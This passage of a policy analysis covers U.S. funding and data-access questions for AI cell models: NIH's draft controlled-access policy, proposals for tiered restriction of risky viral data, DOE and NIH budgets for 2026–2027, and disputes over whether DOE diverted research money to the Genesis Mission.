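NIH may soon restrict much more of the data that cell models need. In a December 2025 draft policy, it proposed controlled access for several kinds of human data from the research it funds, including genomic, proteomic and transcriptomic (RNA) data (NIH, 2025). The draft covers data from human cell lines as well as patients. Comments closed on 18 March 2026, and NIH does not appear to have issued a final version.

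Researchers could still share such data openly if the donor had explicitly consented to this and the researchers' institution judged the risk very low, or if a federal law or international agreement allowed it. For old cell lines, consent is often impossible to show. Doctors took the cells that became the HeLa line from Henrietta Lacks in 1951 without asking her. Data from a new NIH-funded screen in HeLa cells might therefore have to go into a controlled repository even if they revealed nothing new about her family.

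The draft would disrupt the October agreement less than it first seems. NIH has promised Biohub only existing data, and researchers would not have to withdraw data they had already shared, though they would have to assess its risk. The policy would not apply to experiments that DOE or Biohub paid for without NIH. NIH may also exempt summaries, so a table of the average response to each drug might stay open, but a model needs data from individual cells to learn how much they vary.

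The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) asked NIH for a more flexible policy that would judge data by risk instead of by fixed types and support reproducible AI development inside controlled systems. Judging by risk makes sense for cell models, because a thousand drug tests on one common cell line reveal much less about people than RNA from a thousand patients does.

The draft also sets a deadline that could conflict with the embargo. NIH would expect researchers to make human genomic data from 100 or more people available within six months of generating it. If NIH and a company funded such a study together, the company's exclusive year would be twice as long as that. Researchers who missed the deadline would have to share the data when they published or when the grant ended, so the partners might still find a way to keep the embargo.

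### Data that could help someone make a pathogen

Privacy rules protect the people who gave the cells. Some biosecurity experts also want restrictions because AI models trained on certain biological data could help someone design a dangerous virus. They worry more about models that learn patterns from DNA sequences than about ordinary chatbots. The riskiest data links a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads or how well it evades the immune system.

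Axios' *The narrow slice of data that worries biosecurity experts* describes a proposal that responds to efforts such as the Genesis Mission to train AI on huge scientific datasets. Its backers would restrict only data that materially increases the risk of misuse and keep most biological data open. Restricted data would have safeguards like those for sensitive health records. Legitimate researchers could still get it, but nobody could post it publicly and anonymously. LawAI argued more broadly that the Genesis Mission is a good opportunity to modernize oversight of research that could be used for harm.

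Tiered access creates problems even when the restricted tier is small. Someone has to decide which data belongs in it, and scientists who develop vaccines and antiviral drugs often need the same data as a person planning an attack. But nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, so there is good reason to review the few risky datasets before release, though not to delay the rest.

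Most cell-response data would fall well outside the restricted tier. Measurements of liver cells treated with rifampicin, for example, contain no information about how to improve a virus. A screen that blocks human genes and then infects the cells comes closer, because it shows which human proteins a virus needs, but it mainly describes the human cell, and drug researchers could use it to look for treatments. The clearest case for restriction would be an experiment that infected human cells with thousands of altered versions of a virus and recorded which grew best, because the data would link viral genes directly to a dangerous trait.

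Biohub has announced no experiment of that kind, but it plans to study many more cell types and conditions, which could eventually include infections. Biohub could screen proposed experiments for this risk before funding them, while the designs are still easy to change. A virtual cell might also help someone find poisonous chemicals, since a model that predicts which drugs harm liver cells could be used to search for compounds that do. The proposal on viral data would not address that risk, and restricting a few datasets would not remove it, because drug developers need the same predictions to keep toxic compounds out of trials.

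## October to December 2026: Budgets and the dispute over new money

DOE made its five-year pledge on 7 October 2026, a week into fiscal year 2027. Congress had not passed a budget for that year, and DOE still does not have a full one. The White House has asked Congress to cut the department's biology program by more than half. Some scientists believe DOE is paying for its AI projects with money meant for other research.

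### Why Congress has to approve the money every year

DOE can spend only what Congress appropriates, typically in an annual bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations* (2026). The version that the House Appropriations Committee (2026) sent to the full House in May covers only the year ending on 30 September 2027.

A pledge that runs until late 2031 depends on about five separate appropriations, and a new president will take office in January 2029. DOE can sign a five-year agreement with a laboratory, but it normally makes payment for the later years conditional on future budgets. It could avoid some of the risk by setting aside all $500 million at the start, but that is 59% of what its biology program, BER, received for 2026.

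Congress usually sets a sum for a program such as BER and lets DOE choose most of the projects. DOE can therefore pay for cell data without lawmakers voting on the Biohub agreement, but the cell data has to compete for funding with the program's other projects.

The stopgap law keeps DOE at its 2026 funding level until 11 December (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Stopgap laws usually bar agencies from starting activities that had no funding the year before. DOE already pays for basic cell research, so it could probably begin some of the work, but a large new program would be harder to justify.

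### BER's budget in 2026 and 2027

*FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026) compares the 2026 budget with the White House's request for 2027 and the House committee's bill. The table adds DOE's pledge as a share of BER's budget, assuming $100 million a year.

| | 2026, enacted | 2027, White House request | 2027, House committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | $8,400 million | $7,139 million (−15%) | $8,525 million (+1.5%) |
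| Basic Energy Sciences | $2,678 million | $2,146 million (−20%) | $2,779 million (+4%) |
| BER | $854 million | $396 million (−54%) | $800 million (−6%) |
| Pledge as a share of BER | 11.7% | 25.3% | 12.5% |

Much of the requested cut would fall on environmental research, which shares BER's budget with biology. DOE would close a facility for measuring the atmosphere, stop most of its work on environmental systems and cut Earth modeling by 76%, according to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026). Biology would probably be cut too. The House committee would give biology alone $394.9 million, almost exactly what the White House wants for all of BER. The White House would also keep some Earth modeling, which would leave less than that for biology.

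The request would also make it easier for DOE to supply the computing time it pledged than the laboratory measurements, which cell models need more. DOE's supercomputing program would lose only 1% of its budget and would spend more on AI for science. Basic Energy Sciences, which runs the X-ray and neutron sources, would lose a fifth of its budget, mostly from research.

The Senate was much slower than the House. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft on 12 November, after what McKenzie (2026) describes in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* as a long delay. The Senate drafts keep funding for most civilian research close to its 2026 level, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation. If BER follows that pattern, it will receive about $854 million.

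The Senate committee would also limit Genesis Mission work to roughly $467.8 million across three DOE offices, Wilkinson reports. DOE has not made clear whether the cell data would count towards that limit. If it did, it would use about a fifth of the money, leaving $368 million for the Platform, the challenge teams and everything else.

BER's budget is unlikely to fall all the way to $396 million, because Congress rejected a similar request for the Office of Science for 2026. If the two chambers do not agree on a final bill for 2027 by 11 December, they will have to extend the stopgap law or let funding lapse.

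### What the pledge would add or displace

The effect of the pledge depends on BER's budget and on where DOE finds the $100 million a year. DOE could take the money from BER's existing work or add it from another source, such as a larger appropriation. The percentages below compare each result with BER's 2026 budget of $854 million.

| BER's yearly budget | Left for BER's other work if the $100 million comes from BER | Total for BER and cell data if the $100 million is extra |
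|---|---|---|
| $854 million (2026 level) | $754 million (−12%) | $954 million (+12%) |
| $800 million (House committee) | $700 million (−18%) | $900 million (+5%) |
| $396 million (White House request) | $296 million (−65%) | $496 million (−42%) |

If Congress maintains BER's budget and DOE finds extra money, the pledge adds $500 million in research funding over five years. If DOE takes the money from BER instead, total research funding stays the same, and researchers who study microbes, plants or the climate lose what the cell project gains. That may still be worthwhile if the cell data is more useful than the work it replaces.

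At the requested funding level, the pledge would take up a quarter of BER's budget, which would already have been cut by more than half. Even if the pledge were new money, it would not make up for the cut, because BER would lose $458 million a year, or $2.29 billion over five years, more than four times the pledge.

The calculation assumes that DOE spends the full $100 million on work it would not otherwise have done. Some of it may go to experiments or computing that DOE had already planned. A fuller calculation is:

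net addition = spending on cell data − work already planned − money taken from other research

Suppose DOE spends $100 million in a year, but $40 million of that would have paid for the same experiments anyway and another $35 million comes from grants for plant research. The net addition is $25 million. Outsiders could make this calculation for the actual pledge if DOE published a yearly budget that separated new projects from existing ones.

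### The charge that DOE is diverting research money

Scientists had worried about the Office of Science since late 2025, when DOE reorganized and gave AI and quantum computing a separate office. The journalist Adrian Cho reported fears that the Office of Science could shrink and become a home for research that did not fit elsewhere. "We can't abandon the rest of science," one longtime observer of the department told him.

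The charge became more specific in March 2026, when DOE announced plans to merge its high energy physics and nuclear physics programs. All the physicists who spoke to ScienceInsider expected DOE to squeeze their programs to help pay for Genesis. Nadia Fomin, a nuclear physicist at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, said the whole community was very worried. These were predictions by people whose own funding was at stake, though they know their programs well.

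In April, a commercial website for grant applicants published two articles on DOE's spending. In *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI*, Almeida (2026) writes that DOE cut nuclear physicists' program budgets by roughly a third for 2026, even though Congress had kept overall funding fairly steady. In *DOE's AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, Griffin (2026) writes that DOE was moving nearly 10% of the Office of Science's $8.4 billion, or nearly $840 million, to Genesis grants. That would be almost three times the $293 million DOE offered in its March competition, so the figure can be right only if DOE also moved large sums for other Genesis work.

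Better evidence comes from the think tank IFP, which traced most of the money for the December 2025 awards and the March competition to DOE's regular appropriations and to funds that the national laboratories set aside for their own research. The published totals suggest that existing research must have paid for part of it:

- The December awards and the March competition together came to about $613 million.
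- The Office of Science's budget rose by $160 million in 2026, and the July 2025 budget law gave DOE $265 million for AI.
- If DOE had put all $425 million of that new money into Genesis, it would still have needed another $188 million.

DOE could have left some of the $188 million for later budgets to cover, because its larger grants last three years. But it is very unlikely to have spent all its new money on Genesis, so it probably redirected at least some existing research money.

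The Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents scientists and engineers in universities, industry and the national laboratories, calculates that the Office of Science's core research funding fell by 8.4% over two fiscal years. It also says that another $400 million would raise this funding by about 9%. Together, these figures imply that core research funding is now about $4.4 billion, down by about $400 million. Trump created Genesis after the first of the two years had ended, so it cannot have caused the whole decline.

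In an interview published on 20 November, Darío Gil, who oversees both the Office of Science and the Genesis Mission, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Three days later, Wilkinson quoted him as saying that Genesis itself was "limited by funding". DOE is also still paying for other research. It announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship program on the same day as $159 million in Genesis awards (Graham 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

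Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as diversion. Many of the Genesis projects that BER chose in July are about water, clouds and weather. If BER had paid for them by offering fewer ordinary grants in the same fields, Gil could say the money had stayed in environmental science, but a researcher whose project did not use AI would still have a smaller chance of funding.

On the evidence so far, DOE has probably moved some money from ordinary research to AI projects, but the claims that it moved a third of nuclear physics funding or a tenth of the whole office's funding need better support. DOE could settle the question by publishing what each program spent on the Genesis Mission and on ordinary grants in 2025 and 2026. The House committee supports the mission but has asked for more detail on its costs, according to Villafranca. Stand Up for Science Foundation links new reporting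 requirements in the Senate drafts to concern in Congress that agencies are delaying, redirecting or failing to spend research money.

### NIH's budget and the Bio Genesis Mission

NIH promised Biohub existing data and no new money, so a budget cut would not cancel its contribution. A cut would still affect the project, because NIH needs staff to prepare the data, and NIH grants are the most obvious way to pay for the human cell experiments that DOE has little experience with.

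The White House asked for deep cuts to nearly every civilian research agency's 2027 budget. It wanted to cut the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences by 35%, from $914 million to $594 million, and move it from NIH to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to Villafranca, the House committee kept the institute at NIH with the same $914 million.

This institute studies how chemicals and pollution affect health, which is also the subject of the Bio Genesis challenge on chronic disease. Under the White House's plan, the institute would have lost $320 million, but officials could still have described its remaining grants as aligned with the Genesis Mission. The amount of aligned research therefore shows little unless readers also know what happened to the rest of the budget.

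NIH's "aligned" $1.2 billion for 2026 and 2027 has the same weakness, because the yearly split is unknown. Spending could, for example, stay flat at $600 million a year or rise from $500 million in 2026 to $700 million in 2027.

If NIH's overall budget stays flat, any such growth has to come from money for its other research. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* similarly presents the government-wide $5 billion for Genesis as an effort to steer research money towards AI projects. NIH has not yet shown that any of its Bio Genesis money is additional.

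The number of grants can also change while the budget stays the same. Suppose NIH has $100 million for new five-year grants worth $500,000 a year each. It can award 200 grants if it pays only the first year now, but only 40 if it pays all five years at the start, although it will then owe nothing more on them. NIH began paying for more grants in full at the start in 2025, and it made fewer new awards that year. Scientists could therefore find it harder to win a grant even without a budget cut.

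NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, told House appropriators that the agency would approve grants faster and spend all its 2026 money, according to FYI, the American Institute of Physics' policy news service. Spending all the money would not by itself restore the number of grants, since NIH could spend it on a few large payments.

The Senate Appropriations Committee wants rules that would make such changes easier to see. Its *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, which accompanies the bill that funds NIH, tells agencies to send Congress a spending plan within 45 days of the law passing. They would also have to explain any later request to move money between programs, and publish a list, updated monthly, of the funding opportunities they expect to announce over the next six months. If NIH planned a Bio Genesis call for cell data, it should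 appear on that list. At the end of the year, the agencies would report the recipient and amount of each competitive grant.

### Calls for more money and a law

Critics of the administration generally accept that AI can help scientists, but they object to expanding AI programs while cutting the research those programs draw on. Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff at the White House science office under President Biden, welcomed DOE's $293 million competition but did not think it could replace the work of agencies such as the National Science Foundation (NSF). The White House had just asked to cut NSF's budget by 55%, according to *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026). An NSF representative told Liu that the agency's work and DOE's were complementary.

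The discovery of CRISPR, the tool behind today's large genetic screens, supports Ramzanali's point. Biologists found it by studying how bacteria defend themselves against viruses. A program that funded only data for training a virtual cell would have had little reason to pay for that work. Congress seems unlikely to accept the full cut, though. The House committee would give NSF $7 billion in 2027 and the Senate committee about $8.83 billion, compared with $8.75 billion in 2026, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation.

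Gil also wants more public money for science. In April he thanked Congress for its "fantastic support" but said the country would need more to stay ahead of China. He was particularly concerned about a shortage of AI supercomputers. By June he was asking lawmakers to increase research appropriations and pass a bipartisan law establishing the Genesis Mission, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*. Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told Axios that the goal of stronger American science was hard to reconcile with a four-decade decline in public research spending.

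The administration Gil works for has made his case harder. It asked Congress to cut the Office of Science's 2027 budget by $1.26 billion from its 2026 level, while requesting 11% more for DOE as a whole, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*. It also proposed $1.2 billion for a separate AI and quantum office, mainly to support three new supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne. That money would have come from funds Congress had already approved for hydrogen projects, Zhang reports, and both chambers rejected the plan. The computers might have helped train cell models, but the money would have done little to produce the missing measurements.

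Some Republican appropriators support the mission. When a House subcommittee considered the DOE bill on 15 May, Tom Cole, chairman of the full Appropriations Committee, listed support for Genesis among the bill's benefits, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. Chuck Fleischmann, the subcommittee's chairman, called the Office of Science a high priority. Their bill gave the office a small increase but cut BER, so support for Genesis or for DOE science does not guarantee more money for biology.

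In a letter of 21 September, the Energy Sciences Coalition urged the White House budget director, the president's science adviser and Energy Secretary Chris Wright to request at least $10 billion for the Office of Science in 2028. That would be about $1.6 billion more than in 2026.

| Purpose | Increase over 2026 |
|---|---|
| Basic research across the sciences | $400 million |
| User facilities, construction and laboratory upgrades | $520 million |
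| Genesis, quantum technology, fusion, microelectronics and biotechnology | $600 million |
| Training and early-career programs | $100 million |

The coalition also wants the administration to work with Congress on up to $5 billion more, from unspent earlier appropriations or a supplemental budget. The money would speed up AI for science, quantum technology and fusion, and upgrade the national laboratories. The coalition's members would benefit from these increases, but its plan answers the main objection to Genesis because it would expand AI programs and ordinary research together. The $600 million could easily include $100 million a year for cell data, but it would come too late for the first year of DOE's pledge because fiscal 2028 begins in October 2027.

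A law establishing the Genesis Mission would protect it better than an executive order, which a later president can revoke without Congress. The law could define the mission's goals, require DOE to report its results and authorize a level of spending, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The law might not protect the Biohub pledge unless it specifically required DOE to produce biological data.

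Congress does not appear to have passed such a law by early December 2026. In November, Gil was still giving demonstrations, details and technical assistance to committees in both chambers. He told Wilkinson that the mission would take a decade and could not reach its full scale "without Congress making it their own".
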